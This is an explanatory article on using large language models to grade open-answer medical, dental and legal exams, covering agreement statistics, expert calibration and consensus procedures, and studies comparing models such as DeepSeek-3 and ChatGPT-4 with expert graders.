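# Language models as graders in professional education: calibrated experts, disagreement thresholds and human oversight

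## What is graded in professional education and how agreement is measured

Schools of medicine, dentistry, nursing and law, and the bodies that license their graduates, set exams in which candidates write or speak their own answers. Many of these exams are high-stakes assessments, meaning the result decides whether someone progresses, graduates or receives a licence to practise. Experts grade the answers against a rubric, the written criteria and point values for each question. This grading is slow and expensive, and in recent years researchers and exam bodies have tested whether large language models can do some of it. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program trained on a very large body of text that produces text in reply to written instructions.

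Much of the interest in using language models as graders comes from the volume of answers to score. *AI in Assessment*, from the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which develops US medical licensing exams, gives the example of 1,000 examinees who each answer 20 open questions, producing 20,000 responses to score. In Germany, about 115,000 law students sit written exams each year and may wait weeks or months for a grade, according to *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026).

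### The work that graders read and hear

Schools often avoid most of this labour by setting multiple-choice questions. The usual objection is that multiple choice tests whether a student recognises a right answer, while an open question makes the student recall it (Grévisse, 2024, *LLM-based automatic short answer grading in undergraduate medical education*).

The shortest open format is the clinical short answer, which can be anything from a phrase to a paragraph. *Calibration of AI large language models with human subject matter experts* (Hassanein, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on a periodontology exam from Ain Shams University in Cairo. One question asks for five criteria that make a gum defect suitable for regenerative treatment. Another describes a 42-year-old man with a deep bone defect beside one tooth and asks for the best surgical technique, with reasons for preferring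 it to the alternatives. A grader can tick off the five criteria but has to weigh the argument for the surgical technique.

Patient notes are longer. The student sees a patient, often an actor, and writes up the findings, and the grader looks for the key facts listed in the rubric. A summary statement is a related task in which the student turns a patient's story into a diagnostic problem in one or two sentences. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026) compares a statement that says only that a man came in with chest pain with one that also gives his age, his risk factors, where the pain spreads and what relieves it. The study's rubric has two yes/no items (whether the facts are right and whether the statement identifies the patient) and four items scored 0 to 2, including how well the student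 narrowed the possible diagnoses.

An objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, tests practical skills. Students rotate through timed stations, each with one task, such as taking a history or handling an ethical problem. According to MSCAA's *Station 2*, a guide for examiners at UK medical schools, every student gets the same tasks, time and structured mark sheet. The format largely replaced the "long case", in which a student spent about an hour unobserved with a patient and examiners heard only the report afterwards.

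An OSCE examiner watches the student, whereas a language model often receives only a transcript. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, had two models score transcripts of 12 student encounters against 55 elements of history-taking and 19 of presentation. A transcript is enough for scoring questions the student asked aloud, but less obviously enough for the sessions in Dhillon, Lee and Hu (2026), *Evaluating the Pediatric Behavior Guidance of Students Based on Actual Clinical Transcripts*, where dental students had to manage children as young as four. Some of that skill presumably lies in gesture and timing, so the study compared scoring from text with scoring from video.

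Oral boards test candidates for specialist certification, with examiners questioning them about cases. Huang, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Examinees and Graders*, name variation between examiners as the format's weak point. Their pilot used three general-surgery cases and a 0–3 scale with a written description for each level. (Language models supplied the answers as well as some of the grades, so the pilot did not test how models grade a surgeon's speech.)

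Legal essays are the longest of these formats. A German case solution is normally 10–30 handwritten pages long, and examiners grade it from 0 to 18, with 4 as the lowest passing score (the cut score). One exam that Al Zubaer and colleagues used concerned a city's ban on feeding pigeons, which the council had adopted without putting it on the agenda. Students had five hours to assess a resident's challenge to an order enforcing the ban. Two students can reach the same conclusion through different, equally sound arguments, so a grader cannot simply match the text to a checklist.

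American bar examiners have partly broken legal writing into smaller pieces for grading. Their new exam, the NextGen UBE, was first given in July 2026 (FindLaw), and the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which produces it, counts 48 jurisdictions planning to adopt it by July 2028 (NCBE, 2026). Under NCBE's *NextGen UBE Constructed Response Guide* (2026), short answers earn 0 to 2 points. In one kind of drafting task, a candidate earns a point for finding a clause that conflicts with the law or the client's aims and another for explaining the conflict. In the longer performance tasks, graders score the statement of the legal rules and their application to the facts separately, typically from 0 to 4. Question sets and performance tasks, which mix written answers with some multiple choice, carry 51% of the total score.

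### What a wrong decision costs

A false pass is a pass given to work that should fail under the reference standard. The harm falls on people who had no part in the exam, such as a patient whose new doctor misses a diagnosis or a client whose new lawyer misses a deadline. According to the MSCAA guide, patients could be at risk if examiners wrongly judge a candidate competent. A false fail harms the candidate, who may lose a year, a job offer or a training post.

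Both errors occurred in a UK exam for doctors in September 2023. According to the Federation of the Royal Colleges of Physicians' *MRCP(UK) Part 2 2023/03 Diet results issue update* (2025), 222 of the 1,451 doctors who sat it were wrongly told they had passed, and 61 were wrongly told they had failed. The marking was sound, but there was a fault in data processing. By the time the Federation published these figures in February 2025, the 61 had gone well over a year without a pass they had earned. The 222 had to sit the exam again to progress in their training.

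The Federation saw no new risk to patients, because consultants supervise doctors at that stage. That argument is fair for an exam in mid-training but would be much weaker for the last exam before someone practises alone.

### How a language model produces a score

Software first combines the question, the rubric and the student's answer into a text prompt. The model continues the prompt with text that contains a score and, if the prompt includes a request for one, a rationale.

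*Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* (Sidali, Soret and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, with 902 answers from liver and gut medicine exams at Sorbonne University. Each prompt contained the question, several examples of correct answers, any guidelines that human graders had used, the rubric and a batch of student answers. The model returned 0, 0.5 or 1 for each answer. The median prompt was about 1,200 characters long. Hassanein and colleagues told their models to act as an expert dental educator and to give 0 to 3 points each for clarity, accuracy, completeness and language. A script then extracted the scores from the replies. In the rare cases when a score was unclear, two experts read the model's rationale and agreed on one.

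A score produced in this way can vary because the model chooses each next piece of text from a range of probable ones. The same prompt may yield a 1 on one run and a 0.5 on another. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, though Stadler and colleagues caution that even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical replies from a commercial service. The smallest model they tested also produced eight scores that were not on the scale, such as a 3 on an item with a maximum of 2.

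The model generates the rationale as well as the score, and a fluent rationale can accompany a wrong score. *Trustworthy AI-Augmented Objective Structured Clinical Examinations in Nursing Education* (Kubota, Nishimura and colleagues, 2026) lists confident but incorrect rationales among the risks found in early work on OSCE transcripts. It is safer to treat a rationale as an argument for the score, to be checked against the student's words, than as a record of how the model reached it.

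Automatic scoring is much older than language models, and the earlier systems were easier to inspect. With the rubric in mind, specialists chose the features a program would extract from each answer, and a statistical model combined them into a score. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) notes that a model like GPT-4 has no such engineered features, and calls for additional evidence before an exam body relies on its scores.

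There are three common ways to fit a general model to a particular exam:

- **Zero-shot prompting.** The prompt contains instructions and usually a rubric, but no graded answers.
- **Few-shot prompting.** The prompt also contains a few student answers with the scores that experts gave them. Stadler and colleagues used three, picked so that every score level appeared. In one version they added the reasons behind the scores and a request to think step by step, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting.
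- **Fine-tuning.** Developers train the model further on graded answers, which changes the model itself. At NBME, experts mark a large sample of responses as correct or incorrect, and developers use those marks to adjust the model.

The term "zero-shot" can mislead, because such a prompt may still contain a lot of information. Al Zubaer and colleagues use it for all their settings, including one that supplied both a rubric and the instructor's full sample solution. A sample solution shows a model what full marks look like but not what separates a 3 from a 4, which a graded script might show.

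Fine-tuning requires graded answers and technical staff. Al Zubaer and colleagues mention one essay-scoring project with about 17,000 training essays, while their own public-law exam had 16 scripts. NBME reports that current methods work with relatively small datasets, but prompting will often be the only practical choice for a single course.

### The measures of agreement

Researchers usually judge a model by comparing its scores with a consensus score, which combines several experts' scores by averaging, majority vote or discussion. The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of answers on which the two scores are identical. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between them, regardless of direction. An MAE is hard to interpret without knowing the scale, because half a point is half the range of the Sorbonne's 0–1 scale but less than 3% of the German 0–18 scale.

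Exact agreement can flatter a careless grader. If 90% of answers deserve a pass, someone who passes everybody without reading will agree with the experts 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed proportion of exact agreement, and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance if each grader kept their own mix of scores but assigned them without regard to the answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the grader who passes everybody gets.

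Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, so a 4 against a 5 counts as heavily as a 0 against a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) penalises each gap by its square:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of answers that received score i from one grader and j from the other, Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, and k is the number of points on the scale. A two-point gap between the scores counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

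The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes from a different tradition. It is the share of score variation that reflects differences between answers and not between graders:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between graders + leftover error)

The absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) penalises a grader who is consistently half a point harsh. Other forms ignore such an offset, and some describe the average of several gradings, which is steadier than a single grading and can have a much higher ICC. Stadler and colleagues ran each model five times and report an ICC of at least 0.88 for the average of their smallest model's five runs. By the standard conversion, 0.88 for an average of five is about 0.59 for a single run, and a school would normally run the model only once.

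Reporting several agreement statistics does not always add evidence. In the Sorbonne results, QWK and ICC are the same to two decimal places in every comparison, because they measure nearly the same thing on data like these. Plain kappa is usually lower. For one model's second run, QWK was 0.89 and kappa was 0.79. Researchers often describe such figures using a 1977 scale by Landis and Koch, which labels anything above 0.80 "almost perfect". These labels are a convention and do not account for the consequences of a wrong score.

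Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly all answers deserve the same score. Suppose two graders check 100 statements for factual accuracy, and each marks five as faulty, with no overlap. They agree on 90 of the 100, yet kappa is slightly below zero. Stadler and colleagues regard such values as artificially low and prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and would give 0.89 here. That is reasonable for feedback to learners. For a licensing exam, kappa seems the better measure, because the purpose is to find faulty statements and the two graders did not agree on any.

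### Ten answers

Suppose a question is scored from 0 to 5 points, with a cut score of 3, and a model grades ten answers that already have a consensus score.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus score | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Model score | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Both rows average 2.8 and contain six passing scores out of ten. Exact agreement is 80% and no gap exceeds one point, so the MAE is 0.2. Chance agreement is 0.18, so κ = (0.80 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.76. The squared gaps add up to 2, compared with 55.2 expected by chance, so QWK = 1 − 2/55.2 = 0.96. The ICC is 0.97.

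Yet answer 4 is a false pass and answer 5 a false fail. The grader passed one in four of the answers that should have failed. Kappa drops to 0.58 when calculated on the pass/fail decisions alone.

If the model instead graded answers 4 and 5 correctly but gave answer 8 a 5 and answer 9 a 4, every statistic calculated on the scores would stay the same, but no decision would be wrong. None of these statistics takes account of where the cut score lies, though they do depend on how widely the scores are spread. With the same two errors in a class whose scores all lay between 2 and 4, QWK could fall to 0.83.

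Passing a real exam usually depends on the total score across many questions, so some grading errors cancel out. They cancel less if a model is consistently too harsh or too lenient, and the errors that remain can change the result for a candidate near the pass mark.

The same pattern appears in real data. In the Cairo study, the experts' mean was 6.8 out of 12 and both models averaged about 7.0. The better model, DeepSeek-3, had an ICC of 0.87, but it put a third of the answers that experts had scored from 4 to 7, around the line between "incorrect" and "borderline", in the wrong category. Grévisse compared Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro with teachers in Luxembourg. The model and the teachers both gave an average of 68% of the available marks, but their grades differed by more than half the available marks on 215 of the 2,288 answers.

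### Reliability, validity and two meanings of "calibrated"

All these statistics measure reliability, which is whether a score would repeat with another grader, on another day, or in another run of the same model. Validity is whether the score measures what it should, in this case competence to practise. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, give the example of a ten-word spelling test. Any two markers will agree on the result, but it is very weak evidence of how well the pupil writes.

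A model's scores can be almost perfectly repeatable and still differ from experts' scores. In the Berlin study by Stadler and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 gave nearly identical scores across five runs, but matched the experts' exact score on between 59% and 71% of ratings, depending on the prompt.

Matching the experts would not establish validity either, because the experts and the model both use the same rubric, and its faults affect both sets of scores. The Cairo rubric gave half its 12 points to clarity and language, so a fluent answer with nothing accurate in it could in principle score 6, which the study classes as borderline rather than incorrect. Kubota and colleagues similarly worry that automated scoring of OSCEs will overvalue what is easy to detect and undervalue tacit professional judgement. For example, it is easier to record on a checklist that a nurse asked about pain than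 that the nurse noticed the patient was frightened. Sidali and colleagues, whose best models came close to human agreement, say that high agreement is not equivalent to educational validity.

Examiners can compensate for limited reliability by collecting more evidence near the cut score. One scheme described in the MSCAA guide uses the standard error of measurement, which is the typical distance between a student's mark and the mark that a perfectly reliable exam would give. All students sit ten OSCE stations. Those who clear the cut score by two standard errors are finished, unless they have more than one flag for professionalism. Everyone else sits ten more stations and must then clear the cut score by one standard error. This margin reduces false passes but causes some extra false fails.

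The word "calibrated" has two meanings in this field. A calibrated grader is a person, a subject expert who has trained on sample answers until their scores match an agreed standard. NCBE uses "calibration" in this sense, and so do Hassanein and colleagues when they describe their three human experts. (Their title stretches the word further, to cover the comparison of a model's scores with those of the experts.)

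In machine learning, a model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If it attaches 80% confidence to each of 100 scores, about 80 of them should be right. A calibrated model can still be a poor grader. One that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every score is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify the 40% of scores that are wrong.

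## How expert graders are calibrated and reach a consensus score

To test whether a model agrees with experts, researchers compare its scores with the experts' consensus score. To produce that consensus, someone wrote a rubric, trained the graders, compared their marks and settled the differences. A different choice at any of these steps would change the consensus score and therefore the model's apparent accuracy. Two examples are the periodontology exam at Ain Shams University, which Hassanein and colleagues had three experts grade, and the larger NextGen bar exam, whose procedure is unusually well documented.

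### Before the first live answer

At Ain Shams, the faculty agreed on a rubric, tried it on sample answers and then changed only minor wording. The researchers also calculated a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84, which measures how consistently scores on the different parts of the rubric vary together across answers. This is fairly weak reassurance, since a rubric whose parts all rewarded fluent writing would also have a high alpha. The faculty used one general rubric for all nine questions, whereas NCBE writes a separate rubric for each question. With a general rubric, much depended on each expert's own knowledge of what an accurate answer would contain.

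The next step is to choose anchor answers, which show what each score looks like. NCBE calls them benchmarks. Light, Reshetar and Shoemaker (2024), who work on grading at NCBE, want the benchmarks to cover the different ways to earn a point, with a note explaining each score. Bok and Wesenberg (2024), veteran bar examiners who tried the materials in a field test, both praised them. Wesenberg found that examples of partly correct answers removed much of the guesswork.

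Training at Ain Shams consisted of a calibration workshop. NCBE's training for its January 2026 beta test was more elaborate. According to NCBE's *NextGen UBE Beta Test* (2026), grader training opened on 3 December 2025, calibration sessions for team leaders and consensus groups began on 4 February, and live grading ran from 6 to 27 February. Light and Shoemaker (2026) list two self-paced modules, question-and-answer sessions, training in how to reconcile scores, and annotated practice answers. Graders of the older bar exam could attend a one-day workshop the weekend after the exam, in person, by phone or on video, according to NCBE's magazine, The Bar Examiner.

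The goal of the training has changed too. Graders of the older exam rank a state's answers against one another (relative grading), and calibration mostly means keeping the ranking consistent from the first paper to the last. NextGen graders apply a fixed scale, so they have to match a standard NCBE set in advance.

Some exam bodies then test the graders. NCBE's *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) explains that graders get access to live answers only after they complete training and score benchmark answers whose scores are already settled. Light and colleagues describe a check of 5–10 answers at the start of each question, partly as a warm-up. A check that short lets many weak graders through. If passing required at least eight matches out of ten, a grader who matches the standard 90% of the time would pass on 93% of attempts, but one who matches it only 70% of the time would still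 pass on 38%. The published Ain Shams protocol has no test between the workshop and grading.

Finally, the graders mark independently. The three Ain Shams experts scored all 2,358 answers without seeing one another's marks or the models' scores. NCBE's platform hides the candidate's identity and the other grader's score. A grader who sees that a colleague gave an 8 may be drawn towards that score, which would make two matching scores weaker evidence than they appear.

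### The Ain Shams rule applied to three answers

Under the Ain Shams protocol, a gap of more than 1 point on the 12-point scale triggered a consensus meeting. Otherwise the researchers took the mean of the three scores. (Hassanein and colleagues describe twelve items worth up to 3 points each, which would make 36, but their total and their score bands both refer to a 12-point scale.) Here are three invented sets of scores:

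| Three experts' scores | Largest gap | What happens | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 6 | 1 | The researchers average them | 5.67 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 2 | The experts meet | Whatever they agree, probably 7 |
| 4, 8, 8 | 4 | The experts meet | Whatever they agree, perhaps anything from 4 to 8 |

The study classed scores of 0–5 as incorrect and 6–9 as borderline. In the first row, one expert considers the answer incorrect and two consider it borderline, but they don't discuss it. The bands use whole numbers, so a score of 5.67 fits neither band unless it is rounded. In the second row, the experts have to meet even though all three consider the answer borderline.

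The threshold depends only on the size of the gap between scores, wherever they lie. That is reasonable for a study of grading accuracy. For a pass/fail exam, it would make sense for the graders to meet whenever their scores fall on both sides of the cut score, however small the gap.

### Four ways to settle a disagreement

In the third row (4, 8, 8), the expert who gave the 4 could be right. The student may have recommended an operation that does not suit this patient's thin gum tissue, and the other two experts may have missed it.

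**Averaging** gives 6.67. The expert who was right has lowered the score from 8, but it is still nearly 3 points too high, so the answer is graded borderline when it should be incorrect. Averaging gives a correct objection a third of the weight, the same as it would give a careless slip.

**Majority vote** gives 8 and ignores the objection. Dental licensing in the United States relies heavily on this method. At CRDTS, an agency that runs practical exams for dentists, three examiners independently rate each criterion, and the rating that at least two of them share determines the points. CRDTS uses the same rule in its exam on children's teeth and has a separate provision for when all three ratings differ.

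A rule for dental hygienists in the Florida Administrative Code applies the same idea to individual mistakes. It counts only "corroborated errors" against the applicant, meaning errors that at least two of three examiners find. If each examiner independently has an 80% chance of spotting an obvious error, it will count 90% of the time. If each has a 30% chance of spotting a subtle one, it will count 22% of the time, less often than with a single examiner. An error that each examiner wrongly imagines 5% of the time would count less than 1% of the time. The rule therefore protects candidates very well against one harsh or mistaken examiner, but it misses some real faults that are hard to see.

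**A third grader** scores an answer only when the first two disagree. Bok describes this version for the NextGen field test, where a grading leader or more senior grader supplied the third score. In the example, the outcome depends on who grades first. If the two experts who gave 8 grade first, which would happen a third of the time in random order, nobody notices a problem. If the expert who gave 4 is in the first pair, the third grader sees the answer but may well miss the same fault. A third grader with more expertise than the first two would be more likely to catch it.

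**Discussion** is the only one of these methods in which one expert with a good reason can prevail over the other two. The expert who gave 4 can point to the sentence about the operation, and the others can check it. But the three judgements are no longer independent once the experts discuss them. A senior colleague may talk a junior one out of a correct score, and some people give way just to finish the meeting.

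NCBE lets jurisdictions choose between discussion and a team leader's decision. Its platform stores both original scores and the final one, so someone can later check whether, for example, one team leader nearly always sided with the more generous grader. For a licensing exam, discussion with such a record seems the best of the four methods, though also the slowest.

Exam bodies sometimes also regrade papers near the cut score, even when the original graders agreed. The Bar Examiner advises examiners who regrade to consider papers just above the cut score as well as those just below it. If they regrade only the narrow fails, they correct some false fails but miss all the candidates who passed narrowly because of a grading error.

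### What averaging buys

The case for several graders is mostly statistical. If graders' errors are independent and about equally large, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k graders:

ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

Here ρ₁ is the reliability of a single grader, such as an ICC.

| One grader | Average of two | Average of three | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
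| 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The second grader helps most, raising the figure from 0.64 to 0.78. A third adds 0.06, and the fourth and fifth together add another 0.06. This is one reason two graders per answer is a common compromise.

In the Ain Shams study, Hassanein and colleagues report an ICC of 0.84 among their three experts but don't specify whether it describes one expert or the average of three. If it describes one expert, the averaged score has a reliability of 0.94, which would be an excellent human standard. If it describes the average, a single expert has a reliability of only 0.64, which would mean that individual experts disagreed quite a lot and that averaging hid much of the disagreement.

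Averaging graders' scores does not remove errors they share. If the leader of a calibration workshop misreads the rubric and all three experts learn the mistake, they will agree closely on wrong scores. Calibration removes random differences between graders, but it also makes shared errors more likely because it trains them to score the same way.

Graders who follow the same rubric also reproduce its faults in their scores. One NextGen task gave the conclusion of a legal argument the same weight as the statement of the rule and its application to the facts, and Wesenberg was not sure it should. A well-calibrated grader follows the rubric despite any doubts about the weighting, so the scores don't reflect those doubts.

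### Drift during marking

Graders who start out aligned may gradually change how they apply the rubric, which is called "grader drift". Light and colleagues mention fatigue, distractions, compressed schedules and large numbers of candidates as outside influences on grades. Drift is unfair because equally good answers can get different scores depending on when someone reads them.

NCBE guards against grader drift mainly with validity responses, which are answers with known scores that the platform mixes in with the live ones so that graders can't tell them apart. In the beta test, the platform alerted graders when their scores on these answers began to move away from the standard, and supervisors could follow each grader's scoring pattern as it developed. A supervisor who suspects drift can ask the grader to reread the scoring guide or discuss the problem with the team.

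In the beta test, double grading exposed a grader whose criteria did not match the rubric. The grader's agreement with colleagues on four questions ranged from 47% to 56%, while the average for that type of question was 78%. NCBE found the pattern in the reconciliation data and corrected the scores. If both graders had made the same mistake, they would have agreed and the platform would have flagged nothing, so an exam also needs validity responses, which are hidden answers with known scores. The Bar Examiner treats a low adjudication rate and a close match to validity responses as two separate signs of quality. The published Ain Shams protocol includes no validity responses, so slow drift shared by all three experts would have gone unnoticed.

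These controls matter more when no other part of the exam corrects the graders' scores. NCBE has traditionally adjusted written scores using multiple-choice results, which can compensate for a harsh panel. From July 2020, Nevada held several bar exams with no multiple-choice section. According to an account in AccessLex (2023) by people who worked on those exams, examiners had to judge minimum competence directly on each essay, and they relied on multiple graders, careful rubrics, calibration training and real-time alerts.

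### How much training helps, and for how long

There is little good evidence on how well calibration works, although exam bodies rely on it widely. CRDTS, which runs American dental licensing exams, trains and calibrates all its examiners before each exam. ADEX's *Who Can Examine?* describes "rigorous standardization and calibration exercises" for every examiner on another set of these exams. Both are descriptions of policy and include no measurements of calibration's effect.

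The largest samples come from NCBE's successive trials. In the January 2024 field test, 61 graders scored about 37,000 answers. They had rubrics and benchmarks but, according to Light and Shoemaker, no calibration at that stage. About 30% of the double-graded answers needed adjudication. For the October 2024 prototype exam, NCBE added virtual workshops and more validity responses, and its counts give an adjudication rate of 20% across all tasks. The beta test added team meetings and continuous monitoring, and the rate was 19%.

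The fall from 30% to 20% is consistent with calibration helping, but NCBE also improved its rubrics and benchmark notes between the two trials, and the mix of questions changed. Some of the gain probably came from clearer rubrics, though we can't tell how much from these figures.

The results by task are less comfortable for NCBE:

| Task | Reconciled in prototype | Reconciled in beta |
|---|---|---|
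| Performance tasks | 5.5% | 22.7% |
| Legal research, short answers | 17.7% | 12.5% |
| Legal research, one-issue task | 11.8% | 8.4% |
| Counselling sets | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| Drafting sets | 6.8% | 3.2% |

Disagreement fell everywhere except on the performance tasks, where it quadrupled even though the beta graders had more training and better tools. Those tasks are the longest pieces of writing in the exam, and the performance-task component carries 30% of the total score. NCBE acknowledges the exception but still concludes that there were "stable or improved reconciliation rates", which seems too generous.

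In NCBE's most useful comparison, teams that met several times to discuss their grading had much lower reconciliation rates than those that met only at the end or not at all. This suggests that continuing discussion helps more than a single workshop. However, NCBE did not assign teams to meet often or rarely, and conscientious graders may both attend more meetings and grade more carefully. How many teams followed the plan is also unclear. In March, NCBE counted 38 consensus teams and 16 with a leader, which covers all 54. In May, it counted 30 and 14, which leaves ten teams unaccounted for.

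Of 102 graders who answered a survey, 72.5% thought the continuing calibration was enough to keep them aligned. Larger shares approved of the rubrics and the scoring guides.

The dental evidence is on a much smaller scale. Kim, Shin and Seo followed nine professors at Yonsei University in South Korea, who assessed students' fillings twice in 2017 and once in 2018. Their ICC rose as they attended calibration meetings and gained grading experience. The study had no comparison group of professors who graded but skipped the meetings, so the effects of the meetings and the experience can't be separated.

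These results also don't show how long the benefit of one session lasts. The Yonsei professors kept grading during the study, which could have refreshed their skills. The exam bodies act as though the effect fades quickly. CRDTS recalibrates graders before every exam, and NCBE does so at the start of every question and then keeps checking. This caution is sensible, but it means their routine data can't show how a grader would perform six months after a workshop with no reminders. A school that trains its graders once a year is relying on the benefit lasting between sessions, which none of these studies measured.

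### What a consensus score conceals

If the consensus score is an average, a 7 might come from experts who gave 7, 7 and 7, or from experts who gave 4, 8 and 9. A model that gives both answers a 7 appears to be right both times, even though no expert gave the second answer a 7.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects evaluations of language models. It uses human ratings from software engineering and includes no student exams. People rated code summaries, the readability of code, and commit messages, which are programmers' notes explaining a change. The problem is very similar to essay grading, because in both cases several people apply a subjective scale and researchers reduce their ratings to one number.

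Six people rated 400 commit messages from 0 to 4 for how well each explained the reason for a change. The researchers split the messages by how closely the raters agreed. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with any number of raters. Alpha was 0.69 overall, but only 0.40 on the half of the messages where at least two raters were 2 or more points apart. All six agreed exactly on about a fifth of the messages.

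On the contested half, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63. To get a comparable figure for people, He and colleagues held out one human at a time and compared that person's ratings with the median of the other five. This gave an agreement of 0.57, and the difference from GPT-4 was too small to distinguish from chance. Agreement between individual humans was lower, at 0.40, but comparing that figure with GPT-4's is unfair because a median is steadier than any one person's rating.

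Using a fair target did not solve the whole problem. On the few code summaries where three raters all disagreed about how well the summary covered the code, GPT-4-turbo still led the humans by 0.43. The way the researchers chose those items could explain the lead. Suppose they class an answer as contested because two graders gave it 4 and 8. A third grader who gives it a 6 is closer to each of them than they are to each other, and so looks like a better judge even if the 6 was a guess.

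To test this, He and colleagues held out one human rater, used the disagreement between the other two to select the contested summaries, and scored the held-out rater as if that person were the model. The held-out rater showed a lead of 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30, so its apparent superiority on disputed items was not evidence of better judgement. Across all items, the best models from the original studies scored below the held-out humans, and three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, showed no consistent improvement.

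He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, for comparing models. It is 0 for a grader who assigns scores at random and 1 for one who is as close to the human raters as they are to each other. Each item is weighted by the average distance between a random score and the human ratings, minus the average distance among the human ratings, with a minimum of zero. In their worked example on a 1–5 scale, ratings of 5, 5, 5 get a weight of 2.0 and ratings of 4, 4, 3 get 0.67. Ratings of 1, 3, 5 get zero because, on average, they are further from each other than a random score is from them. A model that gives 4 to each of the first two items has a Human-Ceiling Agreement of 0.60.

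This is a good way to rank models on answers that have a reasonably clear score. It would be a poor way to approve a model for a licensing exam, where an answer that experts disagree on may decide whether someone passes. He and colleagues recommend publishing results for each level of human agreement alongside the single score, and an exam body would need to look at those results first.

### Whether experts who disagree can serve as a standard

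An expert panel's scores can serve as a benchmark for a model if the comparison includes another qualified expert. The exam body can then see whether the model comes as close to the panel as that expert does.

How the better model compares with the experts in the Ain Shams figures depends on whether the reported reliability of 0.84 describes a single expert or the average of three. If the experts' errors were independent, a fourth expert of the same quality would have an expected correlation of √(ρ₁ × ρ₃) with the average of the first three, where ρ₁ is the reliability of one expert's scores and ρ₃ is the reliability of the three-expert average. This correlation is 0.89 if the reported figure describes a single expert and 0.73 if it describes the average. The model's agreement with the consensus, 0.87, would be slightly worse than a fourth expert's in the first case and clearly better in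 the second. These estimates are approximate because some of the consensus scores came from meetings. Publishing the three experts' separate scores would show which case applies.

Even with a fair comparison, it matters why the experts disagreed. If one of them misread the answer or was tired, there is a correct score that they will usually find by discussing the answer carefully, so it is fair to mark a model down for missing it. Sometimes, though, the rubric doesn't cover what the student wrote, and the experts have to decide what the rule should be. A model given only the old rubric had no access to that decision, so its score should not count as an error until it has been given the revised version.

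Cases are hardest when the rubric is clear but competent experts still weigh the answer differently, for example when one values a bold diagnosis and another wants more caution. There is no single correct score in these cases, but the exam body still has to pass or fail the candidate, and it does so by following a fair procedure. A model's agreement with the result shows only that it matched the panel's decision, and another equally qualified panel might have decided differently.

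He et al. would keep contested items for human review. That could be a lot of work in a professional exam, since about a fifth of the answers in the NextGen beta test went to reconciliation. It also makes it hard for schools to save time, because nobody knows which answers the experts will dispute until at least two of them have graded everything.

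## How closely language models match calibrated experts

On the dental exam at Ain Shams, DeepSeek-3 came fairly close to the three experts' consensus score and ChatGPT-4 did not. Hassanein and colleagues gave both models the rubric but no graded examples, and each model scored all 2,358 answers from the 262 students.

| | DeepSeek-3 | ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| ICC with the experts | 0.87 | 0.64 |
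| Same score as the experts | 43.3% | 35.5% |
| Within 1 point (of 12) | 62.4% | 44.1% |
| More than 3 points away | 7.5% | 26.9% |
| Wrong category, expert score 4–7 | 33.3% | 51.5% |
| Wrong category, expert score 7–12 | 15.9% | 25.0% |

When either model was off by more than 3 points, it was off by about 6 on average, which is half the scale. DeepSeek-3 made these errors much less often than ChatGPT-4, but when it did, they were about as large.

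Both models did worst around the line between "incorrect" and "borderline", which the study treats as the pass mark. On answers that the experts scored from 4 to 7, DeepSeek-3's kappa was 0.28 and ChatGPT-4's was −0.18, slightly worse than chance. Some errors are unavoidable here, since a one-point slip from 5 to 6 changes the category. The paper does not report how often one expert put an answer in a different category from the other two, which would be useful to know.

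Both models also graded incorrect answers leniently. DeepSeek-3 put 18.5% of the answers that the experts considered incorrect into a higher category, and ChatGPT-4 put 37.1% of them there. Relative to the experts, DeepSeek-3 was about 1.5 points more lenient on incorrect answers than on borderline ones. The estimate for ChatGPT-4 was 1.6 points, but it was too uncertain to rule out chance.

Hassanein and colleagues call this "optimism bias", which may be too strong. Any imperfect grader tends to overrate the answers that experts scored lowest and underrate those they scored highest, partly because no score can go below 0 or above 12. Both models seemed to underrate the best answers a little. Going by the published correlation and spread of scores, DeepSeek-3's score rose by about 0.8 points for each extra point from the experts. If the incorrect answers averaged 5 points below the borderline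 ones, this slope alone would account for about 1 of the 1.5 points. A false pass does the same harm whether it comes from leniency or noise. A stricter prompt might fix real leniency, but it would not make a noisy grader more accurate.

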